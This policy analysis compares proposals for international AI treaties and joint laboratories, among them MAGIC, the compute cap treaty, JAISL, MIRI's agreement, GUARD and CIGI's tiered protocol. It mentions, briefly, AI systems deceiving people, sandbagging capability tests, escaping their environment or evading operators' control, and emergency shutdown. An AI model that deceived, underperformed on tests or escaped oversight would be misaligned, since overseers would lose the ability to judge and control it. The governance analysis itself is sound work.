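Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether a moratorium is politically feasible and what laws would enforce it. They offer MAGIC as one possible scenario and say it could exist alongside other bodies, such as a scientific observatory or an auditor. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries would first adopt national moratoria and then build a treaty on them.

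The paper does not specify voting rules, so it is unclear whether the United States or China would have a veto or whether a majority of small states could outvote both. It also gives no budget or scale of contributions, whereas the CERN Convention of 1953 gave each founder's share to a hundredth of a per cent. It does not specify how much computing hardware MAGIC would have, but it mentions a possible "compute bank" through which outside safety researchers could use MAGIC's computers remotely.

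The paper also gives no start date. Under the schedule in *Taking control*, governments would see a treaty six months after the British summit of November 2023, and most major AI powers would have signed it within twelve. Miotti drafted a treaty for this purpose, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), but no government had signed it by either date.

The largest gap in the proposals may be what happens to AI companies. Developers of narrow systems for uses such as medical imaging or fraud detection could carry on as before. *Taking control* would also let companies train models between the two thresholds if they gave regulators positive evidence of safety. Neither paper explains whether a frontier company would hand over its staff, models and hardware, whether its shareholders would receive compensation, or whether it could keep selling models it had already trained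 above the limit. OpenAI could read the moratorium as banning only GPT-4's successors, while a government could read it as banning GPT-4 too.

There is also no test for "provably safe". Miotti comes closest, with a list of things a company might have to show, such as that its engineers understand how a system reaches its conclusions, that the system cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and that bypassing its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. He calls these criteria illustrative and admits that experts do not know how to demonstrate safety in this sense.

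### The objection to an exemption

The usual argument for a compute cap is that nobody knows how to build systems above it safely. If so, this applies to an international laboratory as much as to OpenAI or an army. Fences and isolated networks may keep thieves out, but they are a weaker defence against a system more intelligent than the people guarding it. Scher and colleagues take this view and reject a joint global project, which they list among the alternatives to the halt they propose.

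Raising or lowering the limit does not remove the difficulty. If the limit is low enough that MAGIC can safely exceed it, governments will ask why their own important projects cannot exceed it too. If it is high enough that exceeding it might be catastrophic, MAGIC should not exceed it either. An exemption could also weaken public support. People may accept that a technology is too dangerous for anyone to build, but they are less likely to accept that only an institution they do not control can build it safely.

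Hausenloy and colleagues do not answer this objection directly, but their staged programme suggests a reply. MAGIC would start with capabilities that already exist, which the world has so far survived, and would go further only after proving its designs safe. It would have no competitors, so it could stop without the risk of being overtaken that a company in a race faces. *Taking control* adds that both MAGIC's researchers and world leaders would need compelling evidence before MAGIC built more powerful systems. A supporter could also argue that an absolute ban might never end, because no one could run the large experiments needed to show that it was safe to lift.

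The reply holds if MAGIC can tell when a design is safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite a statement from Britain's AI Security Institute that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The MAGIC paper quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying that some of a model's abilities are discovered only after a million people have used it, and a secret laboratory would have no public users.

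MAGIC would also have a conflict of interest, because its own researchers would develop the safety tests and, under *Taking control*, it would set the limit that binds everyone else. Its member states would have given up frontier AI in exchange for benefits that arrive only when MAGIC declares its systems safe, so they would have reason to press it to declare them safe early. The treaty could require a separate body to approve each increase in compute, but that body would still need a safety test. Until someone devised one, applying the stopping rule honestly would keep MAGIC at about the level of GPT-4, and its exemption would allow little more than the critics' complete ban.

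## Draft treaties written in articles

In October 2023 Miotti urged governments to create MAGIC and staff it with leading scientists from every signatory country. A month later he and Akash Wasil published a draft treaty that would put MAGIC's compute limit into law but does not include MAGIC itself. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), also from 2023, gives a joint laboratory its own range of training compute. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, published an agreement that creates no laboratory to develop AI. MIRI's agreement and Miotti and Wasil's treaty have full draft articles, which set out exactly what each government would owe the others once the text took effect.

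### The compute cap treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* obliges its parties to prohibit AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same figure as MAGIC's. It sets the lower "Danger Threshold", for which the MAGIC papers give no number, at 10²¹ FLOP. Developers of systems between the two thresholds would have to show that they follow rules on matters such as information security, risk assessment and outside audits. Article II also prohibits AGI and superintelligence, however little computation they need.

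The ban covers possession and use as well as development. GPT-4 is far above the threshold, so a government that ratified the treaty would have to stop people from using it. Companies also could not keep selling such models, a question the MAGIC papers left open.

The treaty measures computation in single-precision operations, which are calculations on 32-bit numbers, but developers do most of their large training runs in 16-bit or smaller formats. A company could therefore argue that hardly any of its computation counts. A commenter on *International treaty for global compute caps*, an online discussion of the draft, pointed out that the treaty also requires reporting of "large concentrations" of hardware without defining "large".

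Article VI is the only article on joint research. Its first paragraph obliges each party to negotiate in good faith to create an international agency, whose main purpose would be to verify and enforce the treaty. Under the second paragraph, the agency "would also be responsible for researching highly powerful artificial intelligence systems" to learn how to control them. Under the third, it would be in charge of adjusting both thresholds. The Moratorium Threshold could be removed once the agency had compelling evidence "that they are able to safely build and deploy" human-level AI and superintelligence.

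Treaty drafters normally use "shall" for a duty or power that begins with the treaty. Article VI uses "would" because the agency does not exist yet and the parties have only promised to negotiate about it. They could create an agency that only inspects and still keep that promise.

The pronoun "they" is a bigger problem because it is ambiguous. If it refers to the agency, Article VI anticipates a body that builds AGI itself, as MAGIC would. If it refers to states or developers in general, the agency would only certify other people's work. Two governments could ratify the text while disagreeing about whether the agency would build AGI.

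Article II also does not exempt the agency. A laboratory on a member's territory could not train a model above the threshold or keep a copy of one, so its researchers would have to find their compelling evidence in theory or in smaller models. The commenter noticed that there was no exemption for MAGIC and thought adding one would be a very bad idea.

Until the agency exists, nobody would have clear authority to change the thresholds. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year, but Articles III and X provide only for review and discussion, with no voting rule. If the negotiations failed, the limit would presumably stay at 10²⁴ FLOP until the parties amended the treaty.

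Article VII requires each party to collaborate in good faith on "effective measures" to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. It does not specify whether benefits means money, access to models or scientific results, or how large anyone's share should be. The commenter suspected that the requirement would make certain countries less likely to sign, presumably those whose companies have the most to share.

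Miotti and Wasil's September 2025 revision leaves Articles VI and VII unchanged, apart from a typing error. The text posted online in 2023 ends with Article XIII, on ratification and withdrawal. The revision adds an article that makes the treaty equally authentic in six languages. Neither change affects joint research.

The treaty would enter into force sixty days after the second ratification. Any two states could therefore bring it into force, even if neither had an AI industry, and the duty to negotiate would at first bind only those two.

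### TAISC's laboratory

As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, Bilge's TAISC would establish an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission and provide for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory (JAISL). JAISL would develop the models above a first limit of 10²³ FLOP and study AI safety and the alignment problem. No one, including JAISL, could exceed a second limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

JAISL's range of training compute runs from one tenth of MAGIC's threshold to just above the estimate for GPT-4. It would include DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4, but GPT-4.5 would be over the ceiling and Grok 4 would exceed it twentyfold. JAISL's monopoly covered roughly the capabilities that companies had already reached when Bilge proposed these figures. MAGIC, by contrast, could in principle go on to build systems more powerful than any company's.

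The ceiling partly answers the objection that an exempt laboratory might build something catastrophic, because the exemption ends near a level the world had already experienced. This holds only while compute remains a fair measure of capability. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has historically fallen threefold a year. At that rate, a training run at JAISL's ceiling after three years would match one that used 27 times as much compute at the original efficiency, which is more than Grok 4's training used. The parties would have to keep lowering the ceiling to hold the laboratory's models at the same capability.

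JAISL's computing would be cheap by the standards of CERN or ITER. At Epoch AI's estimated price per operation for Grok 4, a training run at the bottom of the range would cost about $100,000 and one at the top about $25 million. Enforcing the monopoly would be harder, since many universities and small firms can afford $100,000.

*Urging an International AI Treaty: An Open Letter* asks for similar institutions. Its signatories want compute thresholds with a procedure for lowering them, a commission to monitor compliance, and a "CERN for AI Safety" where countries would pool expertise. They describe the laboratory as a platform for "safe AI development" as well as safety research, so they too would let it build models. They would also give outsiders access to safe models through online interfaces, to reduce the incentive to race. This offer is more concrete than Article VII of the compute cap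 treaty, because a government could check whether its companies and researchers had received access.

### MIRI's agency and its successor

MIRI's proposal exists in two versions with different institutions. The earlier one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, creates an International Superintelligence Agency. It is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. In the November 2025 agreement by Scher and colleagues, the parties instead form a coalition with two organs, an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body.

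| | Draft on the book's website | Agreement of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock in the Executive Council | Majority vote on proposed changes after 24 hours | No change without consensus |
| Exceptions above 10²⁴ FLOP | Two-thirds vote of the Executive Council | Technical Body decides, but any council member can veto |
| Regular budget | All parties contribute, on a scale derived from the UN's | Only council members contribute |
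| Money for safety research | Voluntary contributions | No provision in the article on the coalition |

The Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China, so in the November version those two governments would fund the coalition, appoint its Director-General and hold a veto over all the Technical Body's decisions. Scher and colleagues expect other powerful states to join the council but want to keep it small so that it can act quickly.

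The voluntary contributions in the earlier draft are the closest either version comes to funding joint research. Under *Article III* of If Anyone Builds It, members could pay for work on alignment and on interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its output. The money could also go to test beds, the exchange of good practice and help for members that want to use safe AI. The arrangement is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's network of Nuclear Security Support Centers, which links national centres, so the funds would probably support existing institutes more than a new shared one.

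The Technical Body in the November agreement has seven divisions, which cover chip tracking, the monitoring of chip use, research controls, information, technical reviews, finance and legal compliance. None is a laboratory. However, the Director-General can create new divisions, so the coalition could add a safety research institute without amending the agreement if the council funded it.

### What researchers could still do

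MIRI's agreement restricts research as well as training runs. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, from the earlier draft, names several categories of restricted research:

- better methods for building frontier models, if they improve capabilities or efficiency
- ways of training models across scattered computers or on consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in making AI chips.

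Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but defend their ban by citing the same threefold annual fall in compute requirements. The agreement leaves training runs below 10²² FLOP unmonitored and prohibits those above 10²⁴, a hundred times as much. If algorithms kept improving at that rate, an unmonitored run could match a prohibited one in a little over four years. A single discovery could shorten that period. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute requirements by a factor of 7.2. Other approaches to AI might need so little hardware that counting chips would no longer detect them.

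Enforcement would rely on whistleblowers, intelligence work and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

These rules would be awkward for the kind of joint laboratory that MAGIC's designers wanted, since they hoped to replace today's opaque models with new designs that people can understand. Such a design could count as restricted research, either as an approach other than machine learning or as a better way to build frontier models. Studying existing models would be easier. Under Article II of the November agreement, further training of any model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, which is lawful up to 10²³ FLOP. A laboratory could therefore experiment on an old frontier model, spending up to about $100,000 on computing for each run.

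Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would have to be present at the site. The developer would also have to show the Technical Body its code and data, and could use only methods on an approved list. If France and Germany ran a joint laboratory, the United States and China could each block any of its training runs in this range.

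### Whether development could resume

MIRI's agreement allows authorised development above the cap. Under Article IV, the Technical Body may grant exceptions for model safety testing, medical technology, driverless cars and other activities that the Director-General considers safe. These can include supervised training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Article IV of the earlier draft, in *If Anyone Builds It*, has nearly the same list but requires two-thirds of the Executive Council to agree.

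The list appears to be meant for specialised systems, and Article I still forbids every party to develop superintelligence "by any means". But the phrase about other activities has no stated limit. A Director-General who judged a joint laboratory's next general-purpose model to be safe could authorise it if neither the United States nor China objected. The presumption in Article II would not prevent this, because it treats development over the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence only if the Technical Body has not authorised it.

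The coalition could also raise the thresholds for everyone, with the consent of both council members. In an emergency, the Director-General may change them immediately for thirty days. Article III does not restrict this power to tightening the thresholds, although its obvious use is to tighten one after a dangerous discovery.

In their commentary, outside the articles, Scher and colleagues discuss conditions for ending the halt. They suggest a strong field of alignment research that has solved related problems for years, an established consensus that its methods work, and firm controls on misuse. Another possible condition is "the creation of a globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution". So although they reject a joint project now, they can imagine something like one later. They do not specify who would own it, and all countries could monitor such a project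 without jointly running it.

Readers disagreed about whether this amounts to a plan. In the comments on *New report*, a post about the agreement on the forum LessWrong, one participant responded to the complaint that the treaty has no exit plan. The commenter argued that a governing body with power to change the rules is enough, because it can make judgment calls once researchers produce credible safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), and said that anything more specific felt "pretty fake". This argument is fair about the decision but weak on the research that would have to come first. The article on the coalition gives no organ the task of doing that research, and the later version no longer mentions voluntary money for it.

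### Why two of the proposals have no development laboratory

Scher and colleagues reject a joint global project because it would end the race between developers without solving the technical problem of alignment. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable.

They also doubt that a cautious developer would know where to stop. No one can reliably predict when a system will acquire dangerous abilities, so a laboratory that advanced in small steps might still build a dangerous model. Once such a model existed, inspectors would have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which would require more intrusive monitoring.

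Scher and colleagues question whether a laboratory's early models could do the alignment research. They argue that the first human-level systems may not be good enough to solve the problem, and that more capable ones are more likely to be dangerous. Researchers would also need to trust the systems, or at least be able to get honest work from them without trusting them.

In describing how the halt might fail, they concede that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. This gives supporters of a joint laboratory an argument. Without a lawful international project to turn to, each government would probably start its own, so it could be useful to have a joint laboratory in case the halt fails. But the laboratory would also train many people to build the systems that the agreement exists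 to prevent, which is a serious drawback if a halt is to last for decades.

Scholefield and colleagues also rule out an exemption, but their Conditional AI Safety Treaty of March 2025 contains no general ban. National AI safety institutes would examine each model above a compute threshold, and governments would have to pause a model's development if the institutes found an unacceptable risk. A joint laboratory could operate under this treaty on the same terms as a company. Scholefield and colleagues do not propose such a laboratory, but they discuss an international research initiative as an incentive for states to sign, and note an argument that it could attract technical experts to the bodies that oversee an agreement. They consider trade and the sharing of benefits more promising incentives.

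### Negotiate, cooperate or establish

The drafts use three kinds of wording for joint institutions, and each leaves the parties in a different legal position when the treaty enters into force.

| Type of provision | Example | On the first day | How a government could breach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to negotiate | Compute cap treaty, Article VI: parties will negotiate "to create an international agency" | No agency, and no deadline for one | Refuse to hold talks, or attend only to obstruct them |
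| Duty to cooperate | Compute cap treaty, Article VII: parties will "collaborate in good-faith" on sharing benefits | A general obligation, but no institution | Refuse every serious proposal |
| Article creating a body | MIRI agreement, Article III: "Parties to this Agreement constitute the coalition" | A council with two members and the power to set contributions | Withhold contributions |

If the United States wanted an agency that only inspects and China wanted one with a laboratory, they could argue for ten years without breaching Article VI, as long as both were sincere. The International Court of Justice took a stricter view of nuclear disarmament in 1996, advising that states must conclude their negotiations as well as pursue them in good faith, but thirty years later they have not done so. The compute cap treaty would be no easier to enforce, because Article XII sends disputes to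 consultation and negotiation, and one party could take the other to court only if both agreed.

CERN's founders also had to negotiate before they had a laboratory, but their 1952 preparatory agreement created a council to do the planning. A similar interim body would make Article VI much stronger, as would a deadline.

A duty to cooperate begins at once, but a government can meet it with little effort. If Article VII covered research as well as benefits, a few exchange visits and a yearly workshop might satisfy it. The CERN Convention obliged members to help scientists and information move between countries, and that duty meant more because the same treaty created a laboratory for them to go to.

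A treaty article can create a body without a second treaty, but it does not guarantee that the body will function. In MIRI's draft treaty, the Executive Council has to appoint a Director-General and adopt a budget by consensus. If the United States and China could not agree on a candidate, the coalition would exist without anyone to run it. Members of a joint laboratory would also have to agree on its site, hardware and staff. The CERN Convention avoided some of these disputes by naming the accelerators and fixing the members' shares of the cost in advance.

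Settling so much beforehand takes time, which would delay a compute cap in the same treaty. Someone who cares most about the cap may reasonably prefer Article VI, since the cap could take effect while governments were still arguing about the agency. A framework convention would leave the laboratory to a separate protocol for a similar reason.

In nuclear governance, the institution came before the treaty that expanded its mandate. Scholefield and colleagues recount that a UN conference approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Governments could do the same with AI by founding a modest safety laboratory first and giving it special rights above a compute cap in a later treaty. Until then, the laboratory would have to compete with AI companies for staff and chips.

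## The GUARD institution in A Narrow Path

*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024) proposes that countries first stop dangerous AI development at home, then set up international bodies to keep the restrictions in place. Governments followed the opposite order with nuclear technology. One of the proposed bodies is GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development.

*A Narrow Path* appeared on 7 October 2024, a year after the MAGIC proposal. Wood (2024), in *The Narrow Path questions and answers*, names Miotti as its lead author and the executive director of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against developing superintelligence. Two of the authors posted under forum names. One of them, Tolga, is presumably Tolga Bilge, who proposed JAISL. If so, the designers of two earlier proposed laboratories, MAGIC and JAISL, helped design GUARD.

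### Three phases

Miotti and colleagues wanted a plan that would deal with the risk of extinction for at least 20 years, and that states would coordinate rather than one state imposing it on the others. They divide the plan into three phases, numbered 0 to 2.

| Phase | Measures | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Safety | Laws, policies and new institutions that countries adopt immediately | Nobody can develop superintelligence for the next 20 years |
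| 1: Stability | International institutions | The controls survive rivalry between states and rogue development |
| 2: Flourishing | A science of intelligence and its measurement, and engineering methods that make AI safe by design | Foundations for transformative AI under human control |

Transformative AI usually means AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

GUARD is an international institution, so it belongs with the measures in Phase 1. This is a change from 2023, when Miotti put MAGIC first in a list of actions for governments to take immediately. Under the new sequence, a government could start Phase 0 without waiting for others to agree on a laboratory's site, budget or staff. But Phase 0 is supposed to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and one country's laws cannot do that. Until the international institutions existed, the plan would depend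 on every country with enough chips and expertise adopting similar rules.

The summary that Miotti and colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong does not name GUARD and refers readers to the full plan for detail. It leaves open who could join GUARD, who would work there, how much hardware it would have and whether it could train models above everyone else's limit. It also gives no compute figures and no dates for the second and third phases. *How to Catch a GPU* attributes a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP to a later plan of Miotti's, and that limit may come from *A Narrow Path*.

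### GUARD and the final phase

In the summary of *A Narrow Path*, "humanity" turns to the scientific foundations of transformative AI in Phase 2. The summary does not specify whether GUARD, national laboratories or companies would do this work. It also does not make clear whether the work includes building the AI, since a government could fund a science of intelligence for decades without training a transformative system.

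One reader on LessWrong read the plan as a version of a Manhattan Project for AI, with more attention to international stability and "a ban on competitors". On that reading, GUARD would build the AI, and the ban would give it a monopoly like MAGIC's. A narrower reading, in which GUARD only does the research that would make safe construction possible, fits the summary equally well. A government considering the plan would need to know which reading is right, because only the first would give one institution control of the most powerful technology in the world.

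The emphasis on measurement improves on MAGIC, which had no test for a "provably safe" model. A science that could measure intelligence and predict a system's capabilities might provide one.

However, *A Narrow Path* places the international institutions in Phase 1 and the measurement science in Phase 2. If GUARD could exceed the general limit as soon as it opened, it would do so before anyone had the tools to judge the danger. Making GUARD wait for those tools would be safer, though its researchers would then have to develop them on smaller models or existing systems. A founding clause could require the wait by making GUARD's first increase in compute conditional on a test that an outside body had approved.

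### Rules on what an AI may do

The plan does not rely on compute limits alone. Phase 0 also has four safety conditions:

- AI systems may not improve other AI systems.
- They may not be able to break out of the environment in which they run.
- They may not be "unbounded".
- Their general intelligence must stay below the level at which they could outperform people across general tasks.

ControlAI also uses the first three in *The Direct Institutional Plan*, a campaign that asks supporters to take policies against superintelligence to everyone with a part in the democratic process. A policy brief for the campaign defines an unbounded system as one without a safety case showing that it will not use its dangerous capabilities. The rule against breaking out would cover even authorised access to outside networks, if the regulator considered the access unsafe by design. Under the brief, a separate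 AI Safety Board would define thresholds, which would avoid the conflict of interest that MAGIC would have had. However, the brief is about regulating AI in general, so it does not establish who would set GUARD's limit.

The fourth condition matters most for a joint laboratory. If it applied to GUARD, the laboratory could build strong specialised systems but not generally superhuman ones. If GUARD were exempt, the objection to MAGIC's exemption would also apply to GUARD's.

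Readers objected more to the first condition. One critic on LessWrong thought the ban on AI improving AI would prevent few additional dangers, and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. He preferred a version that kept the other three conditions, burdened developers less and relied more on reacting to dangers as they appeared. The reply on behalf of *A Narrow Path* was that the ban covers only "found systems", which a computer finds by mathematical optimisation, and not code that people write. This would leave most ordinary software alone and affect only a very small share of AI activity.

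Another reader asked whether the definition would include ChatGPT. Developers train such models by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce errors, so the weights are found by optimisation. The reader concluded that the rule was still fairly onerous. Both sides can be right, because systems found by optimisation are a small fraction of all software but include nearly all the AI that people now pay for.

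Under this definition, if the condition also bound GUARD, its scientists could not use a language model to design or train a safer successor. They would have to do themselves some of the research that is meant to be automated under other proposals.

### Better algorithms and a 20-year halt

In the same forum discussion, a reader who had written a rival plan argued that regulating and monitoring large data centres does not easily block improvements in algorithms. The reader considered this the main weakness of *A Narrow Path*.

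A promise of 20 years makes this problem severe. If compute requirements kept falling at Scher and colleagues' rate of threefold a year, after five years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP using about 4 × 10²⁴, roughly what DeepSeek-R1 needed. After ten years, the compute required would have fallen almost 60,000-fold. Progress would probably slow under a ban, because fewer people would be running large experiments and the condition against AI improving AI would remove one source of new algorithms. But even a much lower rate would force governments to reduce their limits repeatedly over two decades.

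GUARD's research, like MAGIC's, could make this worse. A laboratory with many member states would have trouble keeping new training methods secret for 20 years.

### Selling shares and access

The reader who compared the plan to a Manhattan Project suggested that GUARD raise money as companies do, by selling stock and subscriptions to its models. He thought this would make the industry more likely to accept the plan, make GUARD more productive, and shorten the dangerous period of racing. The forum discussion of *A Narrow Path* contains no evident reply from the authors.

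With its own income, GUARD could withstand the loss of one large contributor better than CERN or ITER, which depend on their members' contributions. Shares in GUARD might also compensate the owners of companies that had to give up frontier development, a matter the MAGIC papers leave open.

Shareholders would profit when GUARD released more capable models, so they would want its training limit raised. Subscribers would also expect regular improvements. GUARD would then face the commercial pressure that is a main argument for taking frontier AI away from companies. Governments could reduce this pressure by selling non-voting shares or capping returns, but investors would then pay less for the shares.

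### Who turns a model off

A Narrow Path lets authorities call on a compute provider or an AI developer to shut down a model in an emergency. One reader worried that both would hesitate because a shutdown costs them money. He suggested giving the regulator direct control over shutdowns and letting companies sue for damages if it used that control needlessly. He added that the plan's hardware-enabled governance mechanisms, which are controls built into the computing equipment, were probably meant to give the regulator this control eventually, with shutdown by the company as a temporary measure.

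In 2023, Miotti proposed that MAGIC help run the emergency system. Relying on the provider and developer is quicker to arrange because it needs no new international body. But if GUARD both developed its own models and owned the hardware, this would be a poor safeguard, because the institution under suspicion would also have to act. An outside inspectorate with its own switch would be better.

### Reasons to join

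In June 2025 Apart Research, which organises short research competitions, held a policy sprint in which participants looked for flaws in *A Narrow Path*. A reviewer praised one entry, *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (Giftson T, 2025), for identifying several potential problems, including sandbagging (when a system deliberately underperforms on a test) and the lack of incentives to join the treaty system as formulated in Phase 0.

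This evidence is one entry and one reviewer's comment, and it concerns Phase 0 rather than GUARD. The point about incentives is still plausible, because a state that stayed out would get much of the same reduction in risk without giving up the most capable AI for up to 20 years, as members would.

A joint laboratory could help persuade governments to sign if it offered members research posts, computing time or early access to safe systems. The sequence of phases weakens this incentive, since governments have to accept the restrictions before the laboratory exists. They might sign more readily if the Phase 0 agreement fixed GUARD's budget, opening date and each member's share of the benefits.

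If GUARD could train larger models only after its existing ones had passed a capability test, a model that sandbagged, or deliberately performed below its abilities, could lead the laboratory to raise its limit too soon. Test results would have to come with a way to check whether they showed the model's full abilities.

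## The framework convention with a joint laboratory protocol

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments first agree on general principles for AI and then negotiate detailed protocols. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, published the paper. The joint laboratory would share a protocol on AI safety with four other institutions, and the protocol would also limit what everyone else may build. Under CIGI's plan, countries would accept these limits and the laboratory together, whereas in *A Narrow Path* they accept restrictions before GUARD exists.

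### How the convention and protocols divide the work

The convention would set the objective of "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI for all humanity, and principles such as equity, proportionality and preparedness. It would also create a Conference of the Parties, where all member states meet, and procedures for reviewing progress and settling disputes. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest leaving other institutions to the protocols so that states can sign the convention quickly.

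The proposal lists nine possible subjects for protocols. Three concern benefits: access to safe AI, the use of AI for public goods such as vaccines, and a fair division of the income from AI. Four concern risks: threats to public safety, concentration of power, manipulation, and military use. The other two concern how humanity should make decisions about future AI, including AGI and systems that might be sentient.

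Cass-Beggs and colleagues put public safety first because a catastrophe could kill millions or even billions of people and might be possible within a few years. They also expect rival governments to agree more easily on avoiding a disaster than on other matters. Work on the other protocols could continue at the same time.

This division carries a risk for poorer countries. A government could sign the safety protocol, give up the right to build the most powerful systems, and then find that the protocol on sharing income was never finished. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that people are more likely to accept and honour a promise to redistribute gains if they make it before the gains arrive. By that reasoning, a state without a large AI industry should insist on negotiating the two protocols together.

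*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) favours a hybrid framework convention, with a wide scope but specific obligations where states already agree. Common safety thresholds might qualify, since governments at the 2024 Seoul summit promised to work on them together. A joint laboratory would be harder to include because governments have not agreed on one.

### Four tiers of risk

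The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers.

| Tier | Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible | No coordinated rules, though individual states may regulate |
| 2 | Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards |
| 3 | Tolerable | Only the joint laboratory may develop and run the system |
| 4 | Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until adequate safeguards exist |

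The labels are confusing because a "tolerable" risk is worse than a "manageable" one. National authorities could issue tier-two licences, which might require outside safety evaluations and enough cybersecurity to keep determined hackers from stealing a model's weights.

Tier three is meant to end races between companies or countries, because racing can lead them to cut corners on safety. Moving a system to the laboratory would remove the pressure to race but would not make the system itself safer. The tier is therefore useful only if some systems are too dangerous for a licensed company with competitors but safe enough for a laboratory without competitors. There would be few such systems if licensing inspectors could reliably stop companies from cutting corners.

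Tier four also applies to the laboratory, which partly answers the objection to MAGIC's exemption. JAISL's ceiling is set in FLOP, so it would allow more capable systems as algorithms improved. A ceiling based on risk would avoid this problem, but someone would have to measure the risk.

The protocol's suggested obligations weaken this ceiling. One forbids states to allow systems that pose an unacceptable risk "unless authorized to do so by the international community", but the description of tier four has no such exception. A government that wanted the laboratory to go further could cite the obligation against a more cautious government that relied on the tier.

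### One system's path through the tiers

Suppose a company plans a model that designs proteins for new medicines. If the model only speeds up work that any university laboratory can do, it would probably belong in tier one. If it could also help a trained biologist make a virus more infectious, the company would presumably need a licence. A model that could guide an untrained person through the whole process might have to go to the joint laboratory. One that could direct the work itself and evade its operators' control would probably be prohibited.

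The order of these cases is clear, but the protocol sets no numerical boundaries between them. It defines risk as likelihood multiplied by severity. If scientists put a model's chance of causing a pandemic with ten million deaths at between one in a million and one in a thousand each year, the expected toll would be between 10 and 10,000 deaths a year. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want regulators to use the most cautious estimates within a reasonable range, so regulators would use 10,000. Two governments could accept that figure and still disagree about whether the model should be licensed, sent to the laboratory or banned.

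The nearest thing to a benchmark comes from nuclear power, where a reactor's chance of severe core damage must typically be below one in 10,000 a year. The imagined model's risk would be ten times that limit. A pandemic on this scale would be far worse than damage to one reactor, so the limit for AI should presumably be stricter. The protocol would also weigh risks against benefits. If the model's medicines might save 50,000 lives a year, some governments would accept a risk that others would not.

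Timing is another difficulty. The company needs to know the tier before training, because the tier determines who may train the model, but the best evidence of what a model can do comes from testing it afterwards. Until then, scientists would have to rely on rough proxies such as training compute and model size. These could mislead them about a specialised biology model, which might be dangerous despite being fairly small.

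If tests later put a licensed model in tier three, the company would have to stop running it. The protocol does not specify whether the company would transfer the weights to the laboratory or delete them, or whether it would receive compensation. If the company had already published the weights, nobody could recall every copy.

A model could also move down the tiers as safeguards improved. The ban in tier four would end once "adequate safety and control mechanisms" were available, but the protocol has no test for "adequate". Moving a model from the laboratory to a licensed company would require different evidence, because years of safe operation by a few vetted scientists would not show that it was safe with millions of users.

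Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that methods for assessing these risks are at an early stage but expect them to improve. Leaving numbers out of a 2024 proposal was sensible, since a fixed figure could have gone out of date as quickly as MAGIC's compute limit. The protocol could instead specify who sets the tiers and how they vote. It names a council to set them but gives no voting rule, so the boundaries remain undefined.

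### The laboratory and the other four institutions

The laboratory would run the only computing facility in the world authorised to train systems "above the maximum threshold permitted for licensed development". It would also do safety research on behalf of all countries and provide computing resources for work of global benefit. Four other institutions would surround it:

- A council would make the political decisions, including where each tier begins, which joint AI projects have priority and how to respond to violations.
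- A scientific commission would estimate the risk of different types of AI and advise the council and the agency.
- An agency would write the licensing standards, accredit national regulators and monitor compliance.
- An adjudicator would hear disputes between states and recommend remedies to the council.

If the protein model were in tier three, the commission would have to assess the risk, the agency recommend the project and the council authorise it before the laboratory could begin training. The potential global benefits would also have to justify the work. This arrangement separates powers that *Taking control* would have combined in MAGIC.

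The separation is incomplete, though. The council would also consider the laboratory's recommendations, and the protocol does not limit their subjects. The laboratory could therefore argue for a lower licensing threshold, which would bring it more work, or for a higher ceiling on its own models. The agency's listed duties include monitoring states and companies, but not the laboratory. If the agency did inspect the laboratory, it would be checking projects that it had recommended. A different body, perhaps the commission, should have the power to stop a training run.

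CIGI's plan, like MAGIC's, does not specify the council's membership or voting rules. If decisions required consensus, one government could keep the laboratory idle.

The laboratory's workload is also hard to predict. Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe two opposite scenarios. In one, AI advances slowly while control methods improve, and few or no models need the laboratory. In the other, AI advances quickly without reliable control. Many of the most advanced systems would then have to be moved to the laboratory, and even there, the most powerful models possible would not be trained.

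CIGI's plan does not specify a budget, site, staffing rules or amount of hardware. A laboratory suited to the slow scenario would be far too small for the fast one. The members could start with a modest facility for safety research, which would be useful in either case, and agree in advance how to pay for an expansion.

### The 2025 design paper

CIGI researchers wrote about the laboratory again in October 2025. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) discusses how it could work if countries were willing to accept ambitious forms of coordination. According to a summary on PYMNTS, a business news site, the paper covers the laboratory's goals, functions, governance, security and emergency plans.

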